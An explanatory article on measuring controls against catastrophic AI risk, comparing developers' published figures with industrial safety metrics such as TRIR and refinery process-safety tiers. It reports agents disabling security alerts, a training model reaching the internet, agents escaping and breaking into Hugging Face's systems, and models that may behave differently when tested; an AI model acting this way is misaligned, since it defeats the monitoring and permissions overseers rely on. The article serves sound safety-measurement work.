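# Measuring controls against catastrophic risk in frontier AI safety programmes

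## Catastrophic-risk controls and how AI developers measure them today

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Their safety programmes deal with frequent small failures, such as a chatbot giving bad advice or a coding agent deleting the wrong file. They also have to prevent the few events that would be catastrophic, which in this field means causing many deaths or very large damage. The safeguards against such events are called catastrophic-risk controls. Measuring these controls means finding out whether they are in place where the danger is and how often they would fail when needed.

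Engineers in chemical plants, nuclear power stations, mines and airlines have had to measure controls against catastrophic risk for decades and have developed methods for doing so. AI developers have so far adopted only some of these methods. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) reviewed each stage of conventional risk management in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* and judged that this kind of safety engineering has had "comparatively limited" application to frontier AI. They also found that developers' emerging practices often do not match the established frameworks.

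### Safety frameworks and the events they cover

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out how it will test its models for dangerous abilities, what safeguards it will add and under what conditions it will stop. The first dates from September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more have joined them since. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared the twelve that existed by December 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve contain commitments on safeguards for deployed models. Nine include conditions for halting deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development.

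Most frameworks work in two steps, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. The developer first tests whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it could help cause severe harm. If it has, the developer adds safeguards, tests them, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable before continuing with training or release. OpenAI has two such thresholds, "High" and "Critical". In biology and chemistry, a model is "High" if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, and must have safeguards before release. A model is "Critical" if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and must have safeguards during development.

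The frameworks largely cover the same events. Eleven of the twelve in METR's comparison deal with biological or chemical weapons, and the usual worry is that a model would let people with modest training make a weapon they could not have made alone. About as many cover cyberattacks, since a model might automate attacks on critical infrastructure. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developer's intentions and people cannot readily stop it. Only Naver and xAI use that name, but Google DeepMind, Magic and Microsoft have related categories such as misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) and autonomous replication. Six frameworks also cover AI that automates AI research, mainly a concern because it could bring about the other catastrophes sooner.

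There is less agreement on how large an event must be to count as catastrophic. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, set the threshold in its first safety framework at devastation on the order of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) objected that nobody had justified the numbers, and that the word "directly" excludes harm from several models acting together or from AI as one cause among many. Anthropic has since rewritten the framework, and legislators have added their own definitions, but the objection still matters for counting severe events because the definition determines which events are included.

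### The main controls

The Frontier Model Forum sorts the safeguards on models and the systems around them into five kinds:

- Capability limits: the developer filters dangerous material out of the training data, or tries to erase the knowledge afterwards.
- Behavioural training: the developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests and to keep to its instructions when it works alone.
- Detection and intervention: classifiers (models that sort text into acceptable and unacceptable) and other monitors check what goes into and comes out of the model, and block or flag what looks dangerous.
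- Access control: identity checks, tiers of access, permissions and sandboxes (closed computing environments) limit who can use the model and what the model can reach.
- Ecosystem support: the developer gives governments and other organisations information and tools for their own defence.

Two other controls are model-weight security and shutdown. Weight security keeps thieves from stealing the numbers that make up a trained model and running it without safeguards. Eleven of the twelve frameworks cover weight security. Shutdown is the ability to stop a model while it is running.

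Each of these has known weaknesses. A user can prompt the model with knowledge that the developer filtered out of its training data, and further training on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo a model's refusals. Developers therefore combine several controls. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes using sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model internally, and protection against misuse once the model is public.

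### Incidents, near misses and indicators

Safety engineers use a few terms for what goes wrong and how they track it. The examples below come from a building site where a crane lifts steel, and from an AI developer that tests agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools.

| Term | Meaning | Building site | AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | A human act, a technical object or a system that itself prevents or limits an unwanted event, and whose performance people can specify and check | A fence that keeps everyone out of the area under the load | Network isolation that keeps an agent under test off the internet |
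| Incident | Any unwanted event that the organisation records, whatever its severity | A worker cuts a hand on sheet metal | An agent deletes a colleague's files |
| Near miss | An event that caused little or no harm but could have caused much more | A beam falls from the crane onto empty ground | An agent escapes from its test environment, and staff stop it before it does damage |
| Lagging indicator | A measure of harm or failure that has already happened | Recorded incidents per million hours worked | Recorded incidents per thousand agent runs |
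| Leading indicator | A measure of activities or conditions that is meant to change before harm occurs | Share of lifts with the fence in place | Share of agent runs on which staff checked the isolation beforehand |

The definition of a control is deliberately strict. A safety course for crane drivers is useful, but it does not itself keep anyone out from under the beam. Likewise, a written policy on agents is useful but does not itself prevent agents from causing harm. Near misses are also incidents, but they fit awkwardly into the last two rows because a count of them is a lagging indicator of control failure and a leading indicator of disaster.

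The lagging indicator in the table is an aggregate incident rate, which is the number of recorded incidents of any severity divided by some measure of activity, so the cut hand and the falling beam each count as one incident.

### What developers publish

By late 2026 the large developers publish a good deal about safety. A system card gives test results for a new model. In a risk report, a developer argues how dangerous its models are, taken together. Incident reports describe particular events, and blog posts often describe a single safeguard. All of them contain numbers, which can be sorted by whether they would change if dangerous attempts doubled while the safeguards stayed the same. A count of events would rise. The share of attempts that get past a control, the share of activity it covers and the time it takes to act would stay about the same, because they describe the control.

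Many of the most quotable figures are counts. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a web page of enforcement data, listed 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026), and Anthropic's July 2026 update put the first half of 2026 at 11.4 million, nearly eight times as many. More abuse, better detection or more users could each explain the rise, and the totals alone don't show which did. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six new incidents and a new internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). California's attorney general, who sued the company in November, counted 80 (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). The two numbers are not comparable because one is a batch of new disclosures and the other is a plaintiff's total. Anthropic's chief executive said the same month that the company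 had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). That figure measures work done, but how much harder an intruder's job has become depends on how much remains unfixed, which nobody knows.

The narrative in an incident report can be more useful than the number of incidents, because engineers can learn from it which control failed and how. In one case that OpenAI disclosed, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent thought this included monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts.

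System cards mostly contain measurements of the model rather than of the controls on it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 places the model at the lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons (help with known weapons) and below the higher one (help with novel weapons), which describes the size of the hazard. When Anthropic tested the model as an agent, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of those compared. Those tests left out the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in production, so the result is not a failure rate for the protected product. Some statements in the card do concern controls. For example, Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a way of getting round the safeguards), though how reassuring that is depends on how hard the testers looked.

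OpenAI's system cards for GPT-6.2 include tests of whether agents bypass explicit denials or exceed their permissions. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that a model may recognise a test and behave differently, that rare failures may take long observation to detect, and that monitors may miss misbehaviour.

Risk reports address the controls more directly. Anthropic published its first in February 2026 to evaluate how much catastrophic risk its systems pose. The August edition is 186 pages long, and a new one appears every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) presents an argument made up of eight claims. Several are about the models, such as the claim that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. Two depend on the controls, and Anthropic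 rates these in words. It considers catastrophic harm from known misalignment "likely to be mitigated", and harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. An appendix describes the monitors and blocking measures that support these judgements.

The August report also contained a figure about coverage, the share of dangerous situations in which the required control is in place. Constantin (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. However good the classifiers were, they could not stop anything in that traffic, and an incident count would have revealed the gap only if somebody had misused it and been caught. Later in August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to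 most other internal use of frontier agents, but it did not quantify "most". IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* notes that Anthropic told investors in October that its monitoring does not reach every internal and external deployment.

OpenAI has published several figures that pass the doubling test. One measures how often attackers extract a model's hidden reasoning, which a rival could use to train a copy without safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that the success rate of automated attackers fell from 54.0% to 0.2%. A failure rate per attempt against a stated kind of attack is close to what a reliability engineer would ask for. However, the figure comes from an internal test, and OpenAI changed the model as well as the safeguards between the two measurements. The 0.2% also holds only for attackers as good as the ones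 OpenAI used. Anthropic has worked on this last problem. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated system for attacking its own biological-weapons classifiers, which Anthropic compared with the outside hackers it pays to find holes in them.

Other figures measure how quickly problems are detected and reviewed. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes layers of monitors that watch the company's own agents. According to a Spanish-language trade report, Diario TI's *OpenAI*, these cover every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) and every evaluation for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The cheapest layer forwards a random 5% of the traffic it has not flagged, which gives OpenAI some chance of finding what that layer misses. In September 2026 a model in training reached the live internet through a fault in the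 system that looks up internet addresses. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

OpenAI also replayed the records of its worst incident, in July, when its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. In the replay, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the break-in. The September case is stronger evidence because it happened live. Diario TI points out that the replay is OpenAI's own reconstruction, that no independent validation has been published, and that the monitors were not running in the evaluations where the July incident began. OpenAI had also expanded the system in response to that incident, so the replay was an easier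 test than a new escape would be.

Once a problem is detected, someone still has to stop the agent. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central switch that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* stresses that the 35 seconds are counted only from when the stop instruction arrives. OpenAI has not published independent test results or the number of times it has used the switch. In the September case, 18 minutes passed before a person began to look at the alert, so 35 seconds would be a small part of the delay.

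Nearly all these numbers come from developers measuring their own controls. That may change, as OpenAI has signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, METR, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue such runs. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, though OpenAI calls that an aspiration for now.

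### An invented developer

Each published figure describes one control, measured in its own way, and together they do not give an estimate of how likely a severe event is. An example with an invented developer and round numbers can show how to calculate one.

The developer runs 10,000 agent workloads a week, each a single task that an agent carries out from start to finish. In 200 of them, or 2%, the agent has both network access and credentials, the passwords and keys that open other systems. These workloads are high-risk because the agent could reach another system and log in to it. Over a year, that comes to 520,000 workloads, of which 10,400 are high-risk.

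The severe event is that an agent takes over outside systems at scale, which means that it gains control of many computers belonging to other organisations. Four barriers stand against it:

- Permission limits restrict what each agent's credentials can open.
- Network isolation confines the agent's connection to a short list of approved addresses.
- An action monitor, itself an AI model, reads the agent's actions as they happen, holds back the dangerous ones and alerts a person.
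- Human shutdown lets a person on duty cut the agent off from the model that drives it.

All four barriers have counterparts at real developers. The invented developer also trains its agents' behaviour, but this training is not one of the four. Better training makes agents attempt a takeover less often, which reduces the number of demands, the occasions that call for a control. The four barriers have to deal with the remaining attempts.

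## Why a low incident rate says little about catastrophic risk

An aggregate incident rate is the easiest safety figure for the invented developer to produce, because its staff already log incidents and need only divide the year's total by 520,000 workloads. Companies in other industries have judged themselves by such a rate for about fifty years, and research points to three faults. Minor events are so much more frequent than severe ones that they largely determine the rate. At most companies the count is so small that the rate rises and falls by chance. Severe events may also have different causes from minor ones, in which case preventing minor events would do little to prevent severe ones.

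### Frequent events swamp rare ones

Suppose the developer records 400 minor incidents in one year, mostly deleted files and unwanted messages, and 200 in the next. Over the same period, the annual chance that agents take over outside systems at scale rises from 0.5% to 1.5%. Assume that a minor incident costs $10,000 and a catastrophe $10 billion.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Minor incidents | 400 | 200 |
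| Chance of a catastrophe | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Expected number of events of both kinds | 400.005 | 200.015 |
| Events per thousand workloads | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| Expected loss | $54 million | $152 million |

The incident rate halves while the catastrophic risk triples. In the second year, the catastrophe adds 0.015 expected incidents to a total of about 200, which is too small to see on a chart of the rate, but it accounts for $150 million of the $152 million expected loss.

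Both changes could easily happen together. Better training might make agents more careful with files, and staff who like the results might then give network access and credentials to 600 workloads a week instead of 200. If the four barriers still work as well, and each high-risk workload is still as likely to turn into a takeover attempt, tripling the number of these workloads roughly triples the risk.

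The developer would probably not learn of the change from experience. It has a 95% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe at the lower risk and an 86% chance at the higher risk, so a decade without one would be weak evidence of which risk it faces. Weighting incidents by severity would not solve the problem either. The weighted total would depend almost entirely on whether the chance of a catastrophe is 0.5% or 1.5%, and the developer cannot get that number from its incident log.

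### Small counts are unstable

The best-studied aggregate rate is the total recordable incident rate, or TRIR, which American companies use for workplace injuries. An incident is recordable if someone suffers a work-related injury or illness that needs more than first aid, or that leads to days off, restricted work or a transfer to another job. The formula is:

TRIR = recordable incidents × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

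A hundred full-time employees work about 200,000 hours in a year, so TRIR is roughly the percentage of workers who have a recordable incident each year. A company with three recordable incidents in 350,000 hours has a TRIR of 1.71. Companies report TRIR to their boards and use it to choose contractors and evaluate managers. The swamping problem fully applies to TRIR, because a cut finger that needs four stitches counts as much as a death, and a near miss that could have killed someone is not counted.

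Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, asked whether the number is precise enough for these uses. They treated every hour of work as a trial in which an injury either happens or does not. They assumed that the chance of injury is tiny, that it is about the same in every hour over the long run, and that one injury does not make the next more likely. Under these assumptions the number of injuries in a period follows the Poisson distribution, the standard description of rare, independent events. If a company can expect λ injuries in a period, the probability that it has exactly N is:

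P(N) = λ^N × e^(−λ) ÷ N!

A company with a true rate of one injury per 200,000 hours worked has a 37% chance of no injuries in any period of that length, a 37% chance of one, an 18% chance of two and a 6% chance of three. Its reported TRIR could therefore go from 0 to 2 to 1 over three such periods without any change in its safety.

The same reasoning works in the other direction, from an observed count to the range of true rates that could plausibly have produced it. For events as rare as injuries, the approximation that Hallowell and colleagues used comes down to a short formula. With x recorded injuries, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number is:

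x + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(x + 0.96)

For one injury in 200,000 hours, the interval runs from 0.18 to 5.66. (An exact calculation gives 0.03 to 5.57, so the lower end depends heavily on the method.) If the company has two injuries in the next 200,000 hours, the interval becomes 0.55 to 7.29. Injuries have doubled, but the intervals overlap so much that the company has no statistical grounds for thinking its safety has got worse.

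The interval narrows slowly as hours accumulate. To report a TRIR of 1.0 to one decimal place, a company needs to know that the true value lies between about 0.95 and 1.05. That takes about 1,500 injuries and 300 million hours, or a year's work by 150,000 full-time employees. Two decimal places take about 30 billion hours. Few companies are close to this size, yet many publish a TRIR with two decimals.

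### Problems in the TRIR study

Hallowell and colleagues also analysed real records of monthly injuries, deaths and hours worked from ten construction companies over 15 years. They fitted a model to each company's past total recordable incident rates (TRIR) and checked how well it predicted later ones. The best model predicted the observed TRIR in only 2 to 4% of trials, and the team concluded that TRIR is 96 to 98% random. They needed at least 100 months of data before past rates had reasonable predictive power.

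The test found that a company's past TRIR is a poor guide to its next one, as the Poisson reasoning would suggest when counts are small. But "random" is a strong word for this result, because a model that also included the type of work each company had coming up might have predicted TRIR better.

The study also gives the size of its dataset as 3.26 trillion hours of work, which cannot be right. Over 15 years, at 2,000 hours per person a year, that would be about 109 million full-time workers at ten companies, which is most of the American workforce. By comparison, CII, a construction research institute, collected 2024 safety figures from 61 organisations that had worked 1.9 billion hours in total. "Trillion" should most likely be "billion", since ten companies with about 11,000 workers each would work about 3.26 billion hours over 15 years. The error does not seem to have been corrected.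 The journal version that Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2021) published under the same title repeats the figure, and a trade article from CMAA, an association of construction managers, cites 3.2 trillion hours and "17 years of data". The 17 years come from the summary page of the original report, whose main text gives 15.

If the true figure is 3.26 billion hours, the study's well-known finding of no association between TRIR and deaths becomes weaker. Manuele (2008), in *Serious Injuries & Fatalities*, gives an average of about four deaths a year per 100,000 American workers for the early 2000s. At that rate, 3.26 billion hours would contain about 65 deaths. Construction is more dangerous than the average job, so the real number may have been a few times higher, but that is still few deaths to spread over ten companies and 180 months, and the team could easily have missed a moderate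 association.

The study also makes a smaller mistake in comparing two imaginary companies. Company B has seven injuries in 980,000 hours, and the interval for its TRIR runs from 0.69 to 2.95. Company C has 24 injuries in 6 million hours, with an interval from 0.54 to 1.19. C's interval starts below B's, so the two only overlap, but the study claims that C's distribution fits entirely within B's and that the two records are therefore statistically indistinguishable. Overlap alone does not establish that conclusion, but a direct comparison supports it. If both companies had the same true rate, B would have at least seven of the 31 injuries about 13% of the time by chance. So although B's reported TRIR is nearly twice C's, a client would have little reason to prefer C.

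None of these errors affects the intervals or the 300 million hours, which anyone can recalculate. The evidence that TRIR is imprecise is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it is unrelated to deaths.

### Whether severe events have the same causes

Even a perfectly stable incident rate would be of little use for assessing catastrophic risk if severe events had different causes from minor ones. For most of the twentieth century, safety managers assumed that the causes were the same. The assumption goes back to Herbert Heinrich, an American safety researcher who analysed about 50,000 incidents in the 1930s. For every major injury, he counted 29 minor injuries and 300 incidents without injury, proportions that became known as Heinrich's triangle.

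Heinrich's triangle combines two ideas. The first, which few people dispute, is that small events are more common than large ones. The second is that small and large events have the same causes, so a company that cuts its minor injuries by 20% can expect to cut its major ones by 20% as well. Heinrich's original data are lost, so nobody can check his ratio.

National trends do not fit the idea that minor and serious injuries fall at the same rate. Manuele compared American insurance claims for workplace injuries in 1999 and 2003, and found that the frequency of claims under $2,000 fell by 34%, while that of claims over $50,000 fell by only 7%. *Preventing Serious Injuries & Fatalities* (Martin and Black, 2015) reports a similar gap over 15 years, with the rate of non-fatal recordable injuries down by 51% and the death rate down by 25.5%. Part of the gap may come from under-reporting, which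 would be another reason to distrust the incident rate. A company that pays bonuses for a low rate gives its staff a reason not to report a cut hand, and a death is much harder to hide.

Martin and Black also examined 1,028 injuries and near misses from seven multinational corporations, in businesses from ore mining to shipping. They judged whether each case had killed or gravely injured someone, or could realistically have done so if repeated. On average, 21% of reported cases met this criterion, but the share ranged from 10% at one company to 36% at another. Two companies with the same injury rate could therefore differ more than threefold in their number of dangerous cases.

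They then compared the causes of 55 cases that had this potential with those of 35 cases that did not:

| Main cause | With serious potential | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdown in a life-saving programme, such as the rules for work at height | 42% | 0% |
| Change during a routine task that a risk assessment beforehand could have caught | 29% | 17% |
| Other human factors | 11% | 74% |

The samples behind this striking contrast are small, and the comparison is partly circular because companies write life-saving rules for the kinds of work that kill people. Researchers who first select cases that could have killed someone will therefore find many in which such a rule broke down. The researchers also deliberately left out fires, explosions and similar disasters with many deaths, so their evidence is about events that kill one person. The excluded disasters are the closest industrial equivalent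 of an AI catastrophe.

The best evidence in Heinrich's favour comes from American mines, which must by law report their injuries and certain dangerous events. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, used records from more than 25,000 mines between 2000 and 2012. They asked whether a mine with more minor incidents in one year was more likely to have a fatal accident in the next, and found that it was. Moore, Yorio and colleagues (2020), in *Heinrich Revisited*, set out the results for the mining industry, with and without an adjustment for the number of hours each mine worked:

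| One more of these in a year | Chance of a fatal event the next year | The same, adjusted for hours worked |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 times as high | 1.37 times |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 times | 1.01 times (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 times | 1.01 times (not significant) |
| Near miss | 1.08 times | 1.02 times |

The adjustment matters because a large mine has more injuries of every kind, both minor and fatal. Moore and colleagues treat the two columns as upper and lower bounds, since adjusting for hours may also hide some of the real effect. The adjusted column is the relevant one for judging an incident rate, because a rate already divides by hours. In that column, the two kinds of injury that make up most of a TRIR barely predict next year's deaths. The study therefore gives little support for using the rate to predict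 deaths, even though it is the best evidence for the triangle.

Injuries at the mines do correlate with later fatal events when the measure accounts for severity. Among mines that worked the same hours, those that lost more than 100 working days to injuries in a year were 2.69 times as likely to have a fatal event the next year as those that lost none. Mines that lost 17 to 100 days were 1.79 times as likely, and those that lost 1 to 16 days did not differ significantly from those that lost none.

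Ordinary injuries may predict so little because they tend to have different causes from deaths. In the records, handling materials and using hand tools caused more than half of the recordable injuries, but neither is among the ten leading causes of death. Haulage vehicles and machinery caused nearly half of the deaths. Near misses predicted more, probably because the law requires mines to report only certain near misses, such as roof falls, gas or dust explosions, and fires that burn for more than 30 minutes, all of which could kill.

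The mine results and the evidence from national trends can both be right. A badly run mine may well have more injuries of every kind than a well-run one, in which case its minor injuries would be a warning about the whole site. But preventing minor injuries, for example with better gloves, would not necessarily prevent deaths. Yorio and Moore tested whether minor events predict severe ones, not whether they share causes, and ISHN's *The safety triangle*, a summary of their work, lists common causes as a subject for future research. The mine studies are also weak evidence about disasters. The 2010 explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 people, but it counts as one fatal event in the data, the same as an accident in which a vehicle kills one person.

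### What minor incidents can still teach

A company that stopped recording minor incidents would lose useful information. Krause (2010), in *New Findings on Serious Injuries and Fatalities*, summarised a similar study for seven clients of a safety consultancy. He listed disasters that followed years of low or improving injury rates, including the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, but still advised against giving minor injuries less attention.

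The most useful minor incidents are those that could have been much worse. Martin and Black compare two workers who each break a foot, one by stepping on a rock in the car park and the other when a forklift drives over it. Both injuries are recorded the same way in the official log, but only the forklift accident could easily have been fatal. Manuele similarly thinks that minor incidents can give warning of severe ones when a source of high energy is present, such as a moving vehicle or a live electrical contact. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be broad credentials or access to the open internet. An agent that deletes a file in a sealed test environment has made a mistake, but if it deletes the same file with an administrator's password that it should not have had, a permission limit has failed as well.

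Minor incidents can also reveal a weakness in a control before anything serious depends on it. The OpenAI agent that disabled security alerts had only misread an instruction about Slack, but the alerts were also there for serious events. Such incidents are useful only if someone investigates them properly, which often does not happen. Manuele analysed more than 1,200 investigation reports from industry and found their average quality "abysmal". Many investigators stopped once they had found a worker's error and never asked which management decisions had made it likely.

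Manuele found that a large proportion of serious injuries happen during unusual work or when normal operations break down, but in Martin and Black's data, 81% of the dangerous exposures came up in routine tasks. The findings may differ partly because the studies covered different industries or defined "routine" differently. A developer would be unwise to review only its experimental agent runs on the basis of Manuele's finding alone.

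### Which faults carry over to AI

The swamping problem applies fully to AI developers and is probably worse for them, because they run far more workloads than a construction company has workers, and most of those workloads could not cause a catastrophe. The rate is also easy to dilute with harmless workloads. If the invented developer doubled its workloads by adding 520,000 harmless ones a year, its rate would fall from 0.77 to 0.38 incidents per thousand workloads, even though it still had 400 incidents.

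Statistical instability is a problem here mainly for severe incidents. Four hundred incidents is a large count by the standards of workplace safety, with a Poisson interval of 363 to 441. The interval around 200 is 174 to 230, so on this reasoning the developer's improvement from 400 to 200 is real. But a developer that records six severe incidents in a year can conclude only that its long-run average is between about 3 and 13.

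The Poisson reasoning also assumes that one incident does not make another more likely, which is doubtful for AI systems because thousands of copies of the same model share the same flaws. Suppose that the 400 incidents came from 20 faulty updates, each of which caused 20 incidents before anyone fixed it. The developer then has 20 independent events rather than 400, and the interval widens to between about 260 and 620. A fall from 20 faulty updates to 10 could well be luck. A developer should therefore work out how many separate causes its incidents had before it draws strong conclusions from a change in the rate.

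It is an open question whether minor and severe AI incidents have different causes. AI has no equivalent of the mine records, in which thousands of sites reported under the same legal definitions for 13 years. AI developers do not share a definition of an incident, so their totals would be harder to compare than those of two construction companies.

Whether minor incidents help predict a catastrophe probably depends on the kind of catastrophe. Someone who uses a chatbot to help make a biological weapon doesn't delete files or break code in the process, so a count of such mishaps has no obvious connection with that risk. A connection is more plausible for loss of control. An agent that exceeds its permissions to finish a coding task may have the same training fault as one that exceeds them to spread to other computers, and the same barriers would have to stop both. Incidents like the first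 could therefore be a warning of the second.

But the warning could also fail because a model, unlike a mine roof, may recognise when it is being tested and behave differently. If a model avoided small violations because it expected people to notice them, its low incident rate would not be evidence that it was safe.

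## Defining the severe class of events and counting it separately

A developer that wants to track catastrophic risk has to decide which events belong to the catastrophic class and record them in a separate register. If the class contained only actual catastrophes, the register would stay empty until one happened. The class therefore has to include some events that did little harm, and the developer needs a rule for picking these out of the hundreds its staff log each year. Oil refineries and electric utilities have such rules, and lawmakers have recently written some for AI.

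### Texas City and the refinery tiers

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a distillation tower while restarting part of the plant. Flammable liquid spilled from a vent stack, and its vapour exploded. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, counted 15 dead and 180 injured, and it found safety deficiencies at every level of the company.

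At the Board's urging, BP set up and paid for an independent inquiry into its five American refineries, the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, the former secretary of state James Baker. As Izundu reported in the *Oil & Gas Journal*, the panel found that BP had concentrated on personal safety, which concerns accidents such as falls and cuts, and had made significant progress. BP then took its improving injury rates as evidence that its process safety, which means keeping dangerous substances inside the equipment, was acceptable too. But a refinery can go a long time without minor injuries while the alarms on its towers are out of order.

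The Board also asked the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, and the United Steelworkers union to write a national standard for process safety indicators. According to the API, some companies already measured process safety, but each used its own definitions. The drafting committee took most of its definitions from a set published in 2007 by CCPS, an engineers' centre for chemical process safety. The unions on the committee withdrew in August 2009, and the standard, API Recommended Practice 754, was approved in April 2010.

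The standard has four tiers. The names in the table come from its second edition, the American Petroleum Institute's *Process Safety Performance Indicators for the Refining and Petrochemical Industries* (2016). The last column adds a rough counterpart for the invented developer.

| Tier | What a refinery counts | Who sets the definition | Counterpart at the AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Process safety events of greater consequence | Releases from the equipment that cause, for example, a lost-time injury or a costly fire, or that exceed a set quantity | The standard | An agent takes control of many outside computers |
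| 2. Process safety events of lesser consequence | Smaller releases | The standard | An agent gets into one outside computer and does little there |
| 3. Challenges to safety systems | Occasions when a safeguard had to act or the process left its safe limits | Each company | Network isolation blocks an agent's connection to a forbidden address |
| 4. Operating discipline and management system performance | Inspections, training and emergency drills completed on schedule, and the results of equipment checks | Each company | Share of scheduled isolation tests that staff carried out |

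A release can count as Tier 1 even if nobody is hurt. CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022) lists threshold quantities for different substances, and a release above the Tier 1 threshold counts even if the gas drifts away without igniting. Ignition is largely luck, but engineers can judge from the size of the release how badly containment failed.

The lower tiers are larger because a serious release usually requires several safeguards to fail on the same occasion. Suppose the pressure in a vessel exceeds its safe limit 1,000 times in a year, and each of three safeguards fails independently one time in ten. About 100 of these occasions get past the first safeguard, ten get past the second, and one ends in a release. The refinery can observe the first safeguard 1,000 times but has only one release to learn from. It has to look for the failures, however,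 because the failure of one barrier often goes unnoticed until a second or third has also failed, as the National Academies warned in a study of plants that destroy chemical weapons.

The pyramid resembles Heinrich's triangle, but its lower tiers contain only events and conditions connected with the same hazard. A cut hand is counted only if a release caused it. Tier 4 also can't be compared in size with the other tiers, because it consists mostly of measures such as the share of inspections done on time. A percentage of inspections can't be compared in size with a count of pressure alarms.

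Two later changes to the standard are warnings for anyone who copies it. Chemical Processing reported that one revision raised the damage at which a fire or explosion counts as Tier 1 from $25,000 to $100,000. At a refinery with several $50,000 fires a year, the Tier 1 count would have fallen without any improvement in safety, unless the refinery recalculated its counts for earlier years. The third edition, from 2021, made severity weighting compulsory instead of optional. Without weighting, a $100,000 fire and a disaster like the Texas City explosion each counted as one Tier 1 event.

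### Sorting by what could have happened

A refinery's worst hazards are inside its pipes and tanks, so releases are a natural thing to count. Construction companies and electric utilities have no equivalent single type of event, because their workers die in falls, under loads, from live wires and in vehicles. They instead sort events by potential severity, the worst outcome that an event could credibly have had. A serious injury or fatality is usually abbreviated as SIF, and an event that could have caused one as PSIF.

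PSIFs are hard to identify because people disagree about what could have happened. The Edison Electric Institute, an association of American electric companies, called the existing methods "unscientific" and "heavily biased". It brought together 20 safety managers and a technical adviser to write a more consistent method. Matthew Hallowell, who also led the study of TRIR, presented it for the group.

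The method replaces the open question of what might have happened with four narrower ones:

1. Was high energy present?
2. Did a high-energy incident occur?
3. Did anyone sustain a serious injury?
4. Was a direct control present?

VelocityEHS's *PSIF Practical Operational Guide* (2026) defines high energy as roughly 1,500 joules or more. The threshold is meant to mark the point at which a serious injury becomes the most likely result of contact. A raised object's energy in joules is its mass in kilograms × 9.81 × its height in metres, so a 300-kilogram beam reaches the threshold at about half a metre. Staff seldom need to calculate this, because the Edison Electric Institute's *Safety Classification & Learning Model* provides icons for common hazards and charts for the rest.

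An incident counts as high-energy only if the energy was released and a worker touched it or was close to it. A direct control has to protect people from the hazard even when somebody makes a mistake, so a warning sign would not qualify. The answers lead to seven classes, which the table illustrates with the crane from the building site.

| Class | High energy | Incident | Serious injury | Direct control | Example |
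|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-energy SIF | Yes | Yes | Yes | Either | A falling beam crushes a worker's leg |
| Potential SIF | Yes | Yes | No | No | A beam lands a metre from a worker |
| Capacity | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | A beam lands on a protective roof with a worker under it |
| Exposure | Yes | No | No | No | A beam passes over workers without falling |
| Success | Yes | No | No | Yes | A beam passes over an area that a fence keeps empty |
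| Low-energy SIF | No | – | Yes | – | A worker trips on level ground and breaks a hip |
| Low severity | No | – | No | – | A worker cuts a hand |

Intelex's *Safety Classification and Learning Model* (2026), a software vendor's guide to the method, puts potential SIFs in the top group for learning, together with the two classes in which someone was seriously hurt, so a beam that lands a metre from a worker gets the same attention as one that crushes a worker's leg. The Institute also uses high-energy hazards to score how often direct controls are in place.

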